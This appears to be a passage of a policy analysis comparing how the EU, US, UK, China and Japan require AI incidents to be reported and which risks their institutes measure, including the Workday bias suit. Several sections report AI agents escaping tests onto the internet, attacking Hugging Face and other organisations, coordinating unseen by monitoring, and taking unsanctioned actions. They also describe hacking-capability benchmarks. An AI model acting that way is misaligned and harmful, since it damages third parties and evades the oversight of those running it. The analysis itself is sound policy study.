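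New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could in principle find an incident that the developer chose not to report.

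The deadlines differ widely. If a developer learned of such an attack on 13 July, the last day in METR's scope, and the rules in force by January 2027 all applied, it would have to report by

New York (72 hours): 16 July

EU Code of Practice (5 days): 18 July

California (15 days): 28 July

None of these deadlines starts until the developer knows about the incident. Küsters, citing a conference talk by OpenAI staff, reports that the company's monitoring missed coordination among its agents, which was discovered about two months later through an unrelated outage. A shorter deadline would not have led to an earlier discovery.

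### When the hacked company has to report

| Jurisdiction | Is the attack an incident in law? | Who must report it? | To whom, and by when? | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Disputed, because of the exemption for testing | The AI developer | AI Office, 5 days under the Code of Practice | Only if the Commission or the developer publishes it |
| United States (California) | Only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | The AI developer | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Only in anonymised annual totals |
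| United Kingdom | Not as an AI incident, but possibly as a breach of personal data | The hacked company | Information Commissioner's Office, 72 hours | Rarely |
| China | Yes, as a network security incident, if serious enough | The hacked company | Provincial internet regulator, 4 hours | Only if officials publish it |
| Japan | Not as an AI incident, but possibly as a breach of personal data | The hacked company | Personal Information Protection Commission, about 3 to 5 days | Rarely |

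China has both the clearest duty to report and the shortest deadline, although its rule does not mention AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting network security incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover attacks, faults and other events that damage a network or its data and affect the country, society or the economy. Operators must report incidents at or above the second-lowest of four severity levels, which includes a leak of more than a million people's personal information or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, central government bodies have two, and most other operators have four. An operator that doesn't yet know the details reports the basics and adds the rest later.

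China requires the organisation whose network suffered the incident to report it. A Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face would have to report within hours, while the developer of the agents would have to report only damage to its own network. Regulators would quickly learn that someone had been hacked, but would learn that AI agents were responsible only if the victim could tell. The same problem arises in Britain and Japan, where data protection law requires the hacked company to report if the attacker reached personal information. The EU has a similar rule with a 72-hour limit. Governments have had many years to write rules for victims of hacking, and those rules are more settled than the duties of a company whose software did the hacking.

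In Japan, officials can also investigate under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, but developers have no duty to contact them first. The penalties in the bill outlined in November would change that for the most capable models.

Britain has no law requiring developers to report such an event to the AI Security Institute, but it has produced some of the best public evidence about similar events. In July 2026 the institute published an account of its own tests, in which agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems or people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. This disclosure depended on the institute's own policy.

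### Regulators who learned from the news

The Hugging Face attack became public because OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed it in late July. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, and The Next Web reported that its enforcement unit has 36 people.

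In October the AI Office decided that the two companies had not voluntarily disclosed enough, and sent both requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. An advisory panel of independent experts had warned the Commission that many incidents may go unreported. If the Commission does open proceedings, it will have to defend its reading of the testing exemption, and the outcome will matter for every developer that tests models in private.

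The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relied on its existing consumer protection powers. CBS News and ABC News reported at the end of September that the FTC had confirmed an investigation of AI companies. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC enforces rules against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can ask whether a company misled customers about safety, but an agent's escape from a test does not by itself break consumer law. The demands are initially confidential, so the public may learn the details only if the FTC brings a case.

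A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the suit is meritless. In both inquiries, the companies told the public first and regulators then asked the companies for more information, which is the reverse of what an incident law intends.

### Older applicants and Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that companies using it rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. He and other applicants are suing Workday, alleging that the software's AI features discriminated by age, race, sex and disability. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the court gave preliminary permission for applicants aged 40 and over to bring the age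 claim together. More than 15,000 people have joined.

On 6 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that applicants, not just existing employees, can sue under the federal age discrimination law over a neutral practice that has unequal effects (HR Dive, 2026). In her latest ruling, on 22 June, she let claims under Californian law proceed, along with a claim that the software treated signs such as gaps in employment as indicators of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes Workday's denial that its technology considers anything but qualifications. The judge has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

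On 10 November Workday asked her to stop the applicants from suing as a group, and she will hear the request on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that its customers decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also points out that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail everywhere. The evidence needed is how often older and younger applicants fail with and without the feature. Nobody has calculated this because, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) explains, the data the applicants obtained from Workday do not include ages.

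| Jurisdiction | Is age bias in hiring software an incident in law? | Who must report it? | To whom, and by when? | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if it breaks equality law, once hiring tools come under the Act in December 2027 | The software provider | National market surveillance authority, 15 days | Only if an authority or a court publishes it |
| United States | No, SB 53 and the FTC's inquiries concern other matters | Nobody | No deadline | Yes, if someone sues |
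| United Kingdom | No, but it may break the Equality Act | Nobody | No deadline | If someone sues or a regulator publishes findings |
| China | No | Nobody | No deadline | Unlikely |
| Japan | No, but officials may study it under Article 16 | Nobody | No deadline | If officials publish a study |

Only the EU would treat the bias as a reportable incident. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*). It must report no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the employer using the software becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The report goes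 to a national authority or the AI Office, depending on the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and the Commission's draft guidance would bar it from changing the system in ways that could affect later analysis unless it tells the authorities. According to Latham & Watkins, regulators may order measures, including a recall, within seven days of receiving the report. The provider must report to the country where the incident occurred, but that country is not obvious when someone in Lisbon applies through an American website for a job in Dublin. Freshfields reports that, under the draft guidance, a provider that does not know where the incident occurred should use the business address of the software's user.

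The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that would help authorities spot harmful patterns. For age bias, however, the warning depends on the provider finding the pattern first. Workday says its recruiting tools are not trained to use or even identify age. A European provider in that position that had not tested for age bias could truthfully say it had found no link between its software and the rejection of older people, and so might have nothing to report. Article 10's duty to examine data for bias should make the provider test. EU data protection law is not an obstacle, because it does not give age the special protection it gives ethnicity and health.

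An invented example shows why the duty falls on the provider and not on each employer. Suppose a tool passes 50% of younger applicants and 40% of older ones, and one employer receives 40 applications from each group.

younger: 40 × 0.50 = 20 passed

older: 40 × 0.40 = 16 passed

If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap of four or more people in about four comparisons out of ten, so the employer would have no reason for alarm, and the applicants could not have noticed the bias. The provider, with 100 such customers, would see that 2,000 younger people and 1,600 older ones had passed, a gap that chance would almost never produce. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually below the reporting threshold. The provider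 would therefore have to recognise the 100 small gaps as one infringement.

The United States does not require discriminatory software to be reported and tells federal officials to give low priority to unequal effects. Yet the public knows more about the Workday case than it would probably learn from a European incident report, because lawsuits make companies hand over records and much of the argument takes place in public documents. Those documents show how many people joined the claim, how many employers used the disputed features, and that the plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Court filings also put the number of applications rejected through Workday's software at about 1.1 billion, though its AI did not necessarily decide each one.

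But lawsuits are a poor early warning. The case is in its fourth year, and no one has yet measured the effect on older applicants. To sue, Mobley also had to know which company's software his potential employers used.

Chinese applicants have a weaker legal claim. China's Employment Promotion Law lists ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief as prohibited grounds of discrimination, but not age, and many Chinese employers openly prefer candidates under 35. Japanese law generally bars age limits in recruitment, so an applicant there could complain about the result. Neither country requires a software company to report it.

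### Incident databases and the press

Official reports are scarce or confidential, so researchers and journalists usually rely on three public collections, which draw largely on what others have already published.

The AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, works by submission. Anyone can send in a link to a report of a possible incident. Editors decide whether it qualifies, then give the event a number and attach later reports of the same event to it. Each entry names the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and the people harmed. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025:

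362 ÷ 233 ≈ 1.55

That is a 55% increase in recorded events.

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead of volunteers. It searches news articles for AI-related events, groups the articles that seem to describe the same event, and classifies each event as an incident, if harm occurred, or a hazard, if it could have led to harm. The software covers far more articles than volunteers could, but it makes mistakes that a reader would catch, such as splitting one story into two. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 cautions that news coverage, reporting biases and changes in how the monitor collects articles can all affect its totals, so growth in its records is not the same as growth in actual incidents.

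The AI Incident Tracker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and sort the incidents by type of risk and severity of harm. This makes it easier to check, for example, whether fraud is growing faster than discrimination. But the tracker collects no incidents of its own, so it has the same gaps as the database and cannot independently confirm a trend found there.

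News outlets report some kinds of event far more reliably than others. The Hugging Face attack involved two well-known companies, a new kind of danger and a dramatic story, so it was bound to reach all three collections. Journalists have nothing to write about a biased hiring tool until someone sues. When such a case does enter a collection, it counts as one incident even if it has 15,000 claimants, the same as one embarrassing chatbot answer.

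Language also affects which incidents are recorded, because these collections often draw on articles in English. If 1,000 comparable harms occurred in each of two countries, and the English-language press reported 5% of them in one and 0.5% in the other, a database that recorded everything in that press would list 50 incidents for the first country and 5 for the second.

country with heavy English coverage: 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 entries

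country with little English coverage: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 entries

The database would show a tenfold difference where none exists. These figures are invented, but the effect could easily make Japan or China look safer than the United States. The data would omit the Japanese deepfakes that circulated in closed online groups and most cases that only a local Chinese newspaper covered. Countries with active courts and freedom of information laws would look worse because they produce more documents for reporters to find. In Britain, for instance, journalists could report on the benefits department's fraud software only after campaigners had obtained the department's analysis of it.

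The rise in the totals is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more incidents, more users, more journalists covering the subject or more submissions. The databases are good for proving that a kind of harm has occurred and for studying how it happened, but poor for comparing how often it happens in different places.

### A quarter of countries

Official reporting could correct these distortions, but few governments have it. Of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment, only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents by 31 August 2026. Two-thirds had them for identifying and monitoring signs of risk, about 40% for emergency response and later review, and fewer than 30% for notifying other countries. Many governments therefore monitor for risks without requiring the people closest to an incident to report it. The assessment relied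 on published information, so it may underrate countries that keep their systems confidential, and "relatively stable" is the assessors' judgment.

The study of middle powers found a similar pattern among governments that have no leading AI developer at home. Any reporting duties they impose usually come from older regimes, such as data protection or financial regulation, and apply to the firms those regimes already covered. A bank that uses a model may have to report an outage, while the model's developer has no duty to report to the same government.

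According to the same study, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires near misses to be reported. The 19 unsanctioned actions that the British institute recorded in its own tests might therefore have gone unreported under either law if a company had run the tests.

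## Does the framing cause the measurement, or do other things?

Europe frames AI in terms of rights and has a duty to report discrimination, while the United States frames it in terms of competitiveness and tracks how many months China is behind. The framing may have produced the measurement, but the two could also occur together for other reasons. Britain, for example, may test models for hacking skill because hacking is easy to test and developers allow it, and ministers may then have described the problem to match what their testers could do.

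### What each explanation predicts

One view is that framing comes first and shapes measurement through orders and budgets. A government writes its definition of the problem into an agency's instructions, and the staff build tests to carry them out. The clearest example is the DeepSeek report of September 2025, which NIST introduced as a response to the Action Plan's instruction to evaluate Chinese models.

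The most obvious rival explanation is that some risks are easier to test. An evaluator can give a model a hacking task in a laboratory and see whether it takes control of the machine. Discrimination in hiring depends on the tool, the employer's settings and the people who apply, so a tester needs records from actual use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) found no consensus on what evaluation means. Some people apply the word only to tests of the model, while others include studies of its effects on users and society. An agency that needs firm numbers quickly will start by testing the model, regardless of what its minister thinks the problem is.

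Access to models may matter as much as framing. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers without asking permission. To test an unreleased American model, they need an agreement with the developer, which may limit what they can publish. American reports might therefore cover mostly Chinese models simply because those are the easiest to write about openly.

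Money and staff limit what any agency can attempt. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) explains that the institute, which then had about two dozen researchers, started with significant and plausible risks for which it had expertise in-house or through a partner. Legal powers matter most for harms whose evidence is in private files. A regulator can calculate an employer's selection rates if it can demand the records, but otherwise it depends on the employer to share them voluntarily.

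Companies also lobby over how governments describe AI. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) gives France as an example. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, had warned that compliance costs could kill the company. Donald Trump was re-elected a year later, so American pressure cannot account for the change.

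Finally, the causation may run backwards. Test results may alarm ministers, who then restate the problem.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Framing | Tests change soon after the stated problem does, even if staff, access and law stay the same |
| Ease of testing | Every country measures the same laboratory-friendly risks, and none measures discrimination well |
| Access to models | Agencies report most on models that anyone can download |
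| Money and staff | A growing agency covers more risks, and its subjects match the skills of the people it hires |
| Legal powers | Agencies measure what they can make companies hand over |
| Industry pressure | Tests that embarrass domestic companies disappear first |
| Reverse causation | Alarming results come first and the new framing follows |

Some AI risks are easier to test for than others, which can explain why countries measure some of the same ones. But a hacking task is no easier to run in London than in Tokyo, so ease of testing can't explain why countries differ in what they measure.

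### Before and after the renamings

Britain and the United States provide something close to an experiment. Their institutes started together and jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Britain then renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own in June.

UK AISI's *Blog* lists about 25 posts from before the British renaming and about 70 from after it, up to October 2026. In one of the bias tests the institute published in February 2024, testers gave a language model profiles of teenagers and asked it for career advice. For a teenager who liked French and History and had affluent parents, the model suggested diplomacy in 93% of its answers and a career as a historian in 4%. With less affluent parents, the shares were 13% and 74%. In another test, image generators sometimes produced mostly non-white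 faces when asked for "a poor white person".

No title on the institute's list has mentioned bias since those tests, either in the year before the renaming or after it. In the February 2024 document, UK AISI had already said it would follow the bias tests with work on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on how people feel and what they believe. The institute therefore seems to have begun moving away from bias a year before it was renamed. In the statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle said the new name reflected the priorities that staff had "always focussed on". That was wrong about the institute's first months but close to right about the year before the renaming.

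The renaming formalized a shift that was already under way. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected, in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the government had explicitly removed bias from the remit without making clear whether anyone else would deal with it. Kyle told a parliamentary committee that his department was handling bias elsewhere, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on remedies.

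Other research on society grew after the renaming. The institute's blog has one post labelled "Human Influence" from before the change and four from after it, on persuasion, voters' use of chatbots, flattery by chatbots and whether AI systems admit to being AI. The institute also ran a pilot study of productivity at work. This research fits the staff explanation, because the institute had put Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, in charge of research on societal impacts, but none of it fits a narrow security framing. Staff numbers alone explain less, because the bias tests have not returned even though the AI Security Institute now has over 100 technical staff, at least four times as many researchers as in early 2024.

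American output changed more. An archived page from NIST (2025) lists its work under the Biden administration's order, including reports on generative AI, secure software and synthetic content such as deepfakes. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (2024) had invited more research on synthetic content. Its last major guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), was a second draft. The renamed centre's list at NIST, which runs to late 2026, has no entry on synthetic content and no final version of that guidance. Its evaluations of particular models since the renaming all concern models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The only listed evaluation devoted to an American model is a joint test with Britain from late 2024.

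| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Bias tests, last published a year before the renaming | Work on synthetic content, and reports devoted to American models |
| Continued | Tests of hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous agents | Tests of agent hijacking, guidance on how to evaluate models, and joint tests with Britain |
| New | Research on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images | Comparisons of Chinese and American models, and censorship scores that later disappeared |

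Some American work changed only its label. A Chinese blog's repost of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) keeps the original byline and date, 17 January 2025. The official copy now appears under the institute's new name, CAISI, and lists CAISI staff as authors. Eight months after the study came out, hijacking was one of the headline comparisons with DeepSeek. Measurement of hijacking continued under the new framing, but for a different purpose.

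Limited access can't fully explain why the United States stopped reporting on its own companies' models, unless its renegotiated agreements are much stricter than Britain's. After officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports, it was publishing again by 17 July, on GLM-5.2. That fits the access explanation, because nobody needs an agreement to test an open model. But the American institute had published results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 under voluntary arrangements with their developers. Britain also has voluntary access, and it has published named results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

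Framing can get a measurement started without keeping it going, as one case shows. The Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, the measurement that best fits the American framing. Yet the GLM-5.2 assessment has no such test. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing these results and why the administration had reportedly blocked some of CAISI's assessments.

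### The joint test of Kimi K3

If framing affected the results themselves, two governments with different framings should get different numbers from the same model. A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the British and American centres published a single joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The testers used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets in turning each flaw into an attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The second test, The Last Ones, is the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts at it. The American average on ExploitBench comes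 from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which took it from the report's chart.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the most capable |

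The failure on code execution is solid evidence, since a model that could take over one target in ten would have only about a 1 in 75 chance of failing all 41 tasks. The single complete attack also matters because it means a model that anyone could soon download could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended company without help. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The two centres list several limits of the report. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the centres could run, so Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The centres switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. The simulated network had no defenders and included a deliberate way in.

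The choice of comparison matters even more. The 76% is an average for the most recent American models with strong hacking skills. In its GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at 38% on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 41%. Kimi K3 trails the newest group by 44 points but would trail GPT-5.5 by less than 10. The two sets of scores don't match perfectly, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in one and 24% in the other, but that difference is too small to change the conclusion.

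The two centres published the same findings in the same words, but their governments then used them differently. Lutnick presented the report as evidence that the United States leads because it has "the greatest innovators and technologists the world has ever seen". The British institute had just published its own study of the gap between open and closed models, which described the gap as "preparation time" for people who defend networks. The same eight-month lead that reassures an official who wants to stay ahead of China alarms one who has to secure hospitals before attackers can download models with the same abilities.

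*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a commentary published the next day by the British policy institute Chatham House, criticised the argument itself, saying that Washington and Beijing had spent the week disputing whose models the world should use when the most important news was the attack on Hugging Face, which a model had actually carried out. The comparison was also out of date within three weeks, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which trailed only two American models in the company's own ExploitBench tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

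### Four to seven months, or eight

The best-known British and American estimates of the gap between open and closed models seem to disagree. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

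The two estimates measure different things. The British one covers only hacking and compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. The American one compares Chinese models with American ones and gives hacking only one-fifth of the weight. The methods also differ. British testers ran 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for an earlier closed model with similar results. They made the same comparison using simulated networks. CAISI used all its benchmarks to estimate a single ability score for each model.

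| Tester | Model | Subject | Earlier model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| United Kingdom | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| United States | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| United States | GLM-5.2 | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| United Kingdom | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
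| United States | DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |

When both governments tested GLM-5.2 on hacking, they matched it with the same American model, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The apparent disagreement comes from the choice of subject and model. Framing probably influenced that choice, since a government worried about attackers has more use for a hacking score than for one that includes mathematics.

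Neither figure measures how far ahead the newest closed models are. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a model from before those jumps. It was four months behind the model it matched, even though the gap to the best closed model had grown. The institute cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jumps. It also treats its results on simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and a model may stall because of poor long-range planning rather than poor hacking skill.

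### Where different framings meet

Governments that disagree about what problem AI poses still test for some of the same dangers. The British and American lists, Europe's Code of Practice and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests all include weapons and cyberattacks. The British, European and Shanghai work also covers loss of control, and the bill Japan outlined in November concerns cyberattacks. The EU frames AI as a matter of rights, but it still makes developers test whether their models could help with biological weapons.

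Ease of testing explains much of this, and shared tools probably explain more. In April 2024 the British institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on models, and CAISI used it to test DeepSeek V4 Pro as an agent. Once a testing centre has the software and a bank of tasks, adding another model takes little work. There is no comparable kit for auditing a company's hiring records. Still, the career-advice experiment suggests that being limited to laboratory tests is less of an obstacle than it seems. Two dozen researchers compared a model's advice to richer and poorer teenagers while they were still building a new institute. The test could not show what happened to any real teenager, but a test on a simulated network with no defenders can't show what would happen in a real attack either.

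The countries also agree less than the lists suggest. China's binding tests cover what chatbots write, and its work on weapons is voluntary. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priority risks, and does not mention loss of control. The American centre came to that subject through its work on incidents. By late 2026 its list at NIST included key practices for dealing with incidents during the training and evaluation of models, which is when OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

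### When results change the framing

That sequence fits reverse causation, as do others. In his February 2025 letter on the British renaming, Kyle cited a clear upward trend over 18 months in the abilities most relevant to national security. The institute had itself measured part of such a trend, finding that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In the United States, officials moved towards classified testing after models such as Mythos raised their fears of cyberattacks. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators cited the OpenAI incident and wrote that the federal government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge".

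However, people can interpret the same results differently. By early 2024 the British institute had alarming findings about both biology and bias, but when ministers renamed it a year later, they based the name on the biological risks and excluded bias. Politicians also interpret similar events differently. The senators treated the escape of American agents as a reason for the government to watch all advanced models. When a researcher reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test onto the open internet, Khanna asked how the Commerce Department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. Results on benchmarks designed for a race have also become a new argument for racing. *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), a press release from Senator Cotton's office, quotes the Republican senator's view that recent progress in Chinese models "highlights alarming gaps" in the American position.

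### How much each explanation accounts for

Framing seems to account for most of the difference in what the American and British centres publish about frontier models. They had similar origins, tests and access in 2024, and the largest American changes followed written instructions. The agreement on GLM-5.2 suggests that framing accounts for very little of the difference in their numerical results. Framing is also a weaker explanation in Britain, where the bias tests lapsed before the government renamed the institute.

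Ease of testing best explains why so many governments measure hacking and so few measure discrimination. Staffing and access to models also limit what an agency can measure. No agency can report on a model it has never seen, and the American centre, with its small budget and unstable leadership, could hardly match the range of British work under any framing.

Legal powers matter little for testing frontier models, which Britain does without any, but they matter a great deal for measuring everyday harms, because employers do not volunteer their hiring records. But a government's powers also partly reflect what it wants to know. The letter from Senator Schiff's office describes how the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked authority in June 2026 to issue an order to Anthropic over access to its models, although the same department's testing centre relies on voluntary agreements. A June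 bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The influence of industry pressure is the hardest to judge, because companies often lobby for a framing and leave the government to draw the conclusions. In July 2026 lobbyists were urging Washington to treat open models as a security threat instead of as competition, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Industry pressure would explain why reports on American models disappeared and why CAISI is officially tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. But CAISI also published a cost comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro that was unflattering to the American side, and Britain regularly publishes results on American models'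 hacking skills and names their makers. Lobbying may well have shaped the framing, but there is no good public evidence that it changed a particular test.

### A study that could settle it

Publication lists are a poor record of what agencies measure. The AI Security Institute says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A better study would start with a confidential register of every test that each national institute planned, ran or cancelled since 2023. The register would record each test's date, subject, cost and terms of access, and who asked for it. Two researchers would classify the tests by subject without knowing the agency or date.

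They could then compare the agencies whose governments had changed their stated problem with those whose governments had not. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests for social harms fell from 20% to 8% of the work at the renamed institutes, and from 18% to 14% elsewhere. The decline elsewhere would reflect whatever affected everyone, such as the arrival of models that are much better at hacking. The part that might be due to the new framing would be

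(8 − 20) − (14 − 18) = −12 + 4 = −8 percentage points

With so few institutes, chance would be a serious problem. If 11 took part and two had been renamed, there would be 55 possible pairs, so the renamed pair would show the two largest declines by chance about once in 55 times. That result would be respectable evidence, but a smaller effect would be indistinguishable from chance. The dates would help separate framing from reverse causation by showing whether the alarming results came before or after the minister's speech. The cancelled tests would help identify industry pressure if the register recorded who had objected.

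Even this study could not rule out a hidden cause of both the new framing and the new tests, such as a change of government, but an experiment could. Researchers would give officials from several countries the same evidence, budget and list of possible tests, and randomly assign each official a ministerial statement describing AI as a threat to rights, a race or a danger to security. If officials given different statements chose nearly the same tests, framing would be a much weaker explanation than the American record suggests. The experiment would be artificial, because officials would not risk their careers by choosing the wrong test, so it would need to be used alongside the register.

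## What each framing leaves unmeasured

Even a complete register of the tests that national institutes planned, ran or cancelled would omit the tests nobody thought of. A researcher can find those only by starting with a list of risks and checking who, if anyone, measures each one.

### Four kinds of gap

Some risks go unmeasured because a government does not count them as harms. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a comparison of government rules and company policies, found only one document that treated damage to working life as a risk of AI. That document, President Biden's 2023 executive order, mentioned worse jobs and undue surveillance of workers. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

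In other cases a government names the harm, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Europe's Code of Practice requires developers of the most capable models to carry out "state of the art" risk modelling, which means working out how a model could lead to a disaster and how likely that is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define "state of the art" and that experts do not agree on what it is. Two developers could therefore both comply and still produce estimates that nobody can compare.

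Sometimes somebody measures a risk, but the public never sees the result. Chinese companies must test their chatbots before launch, but someone choosing between two chatbots cannot find out which one gave away personal information more often in testing.

Finally, a government may look for a risk only in other countries' models. CAISI scored Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points but published no similar score for American models' agreement with American official positions.

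These gaps need different remedies. Lawmakers have to decide whether something is a harm, while developing a missing method takes research money. Officials could publish a withheld score now. A test that CAISI already runs on Chinese models would work just as well on American ones, if the government wanted the results.

### Ten risks in five jurisdictions

In the table below, "Duty" means that binding law requires someone to test AI systems for the risk, assess it or report it. "Voluntary" means that no law requires this, but a public body does it or official guidance asks companies to. "No" means that neither happens regularly. "State duty" marks American requirements that come from state law. The table errs toward counting risks as measured, since a duty counts even if the measurement is crude or the result stays secret.

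| Risk | European Union | United States | United Kingdom | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty from December 2027 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Duty | Voluntary |
| Privacy | Duty | State duty | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Political manipulation | Duty | Voluntary, Chinese models only | Voluntary | Duty | Voluntary |
| Emotional dependence | No | No | Voluntary | Duty | No |
| Cyberattack | Duty | State duty | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
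| Biological weapons | Duty | State duty | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Loss of control | Duty | State duty | Voluntary | Voluntary | No |
| Job loss | No | No | No | No | No |
| Environmental cost | Duty | No | No | No | No |
| Concentration of power | No | No | Voluntary | No | No |

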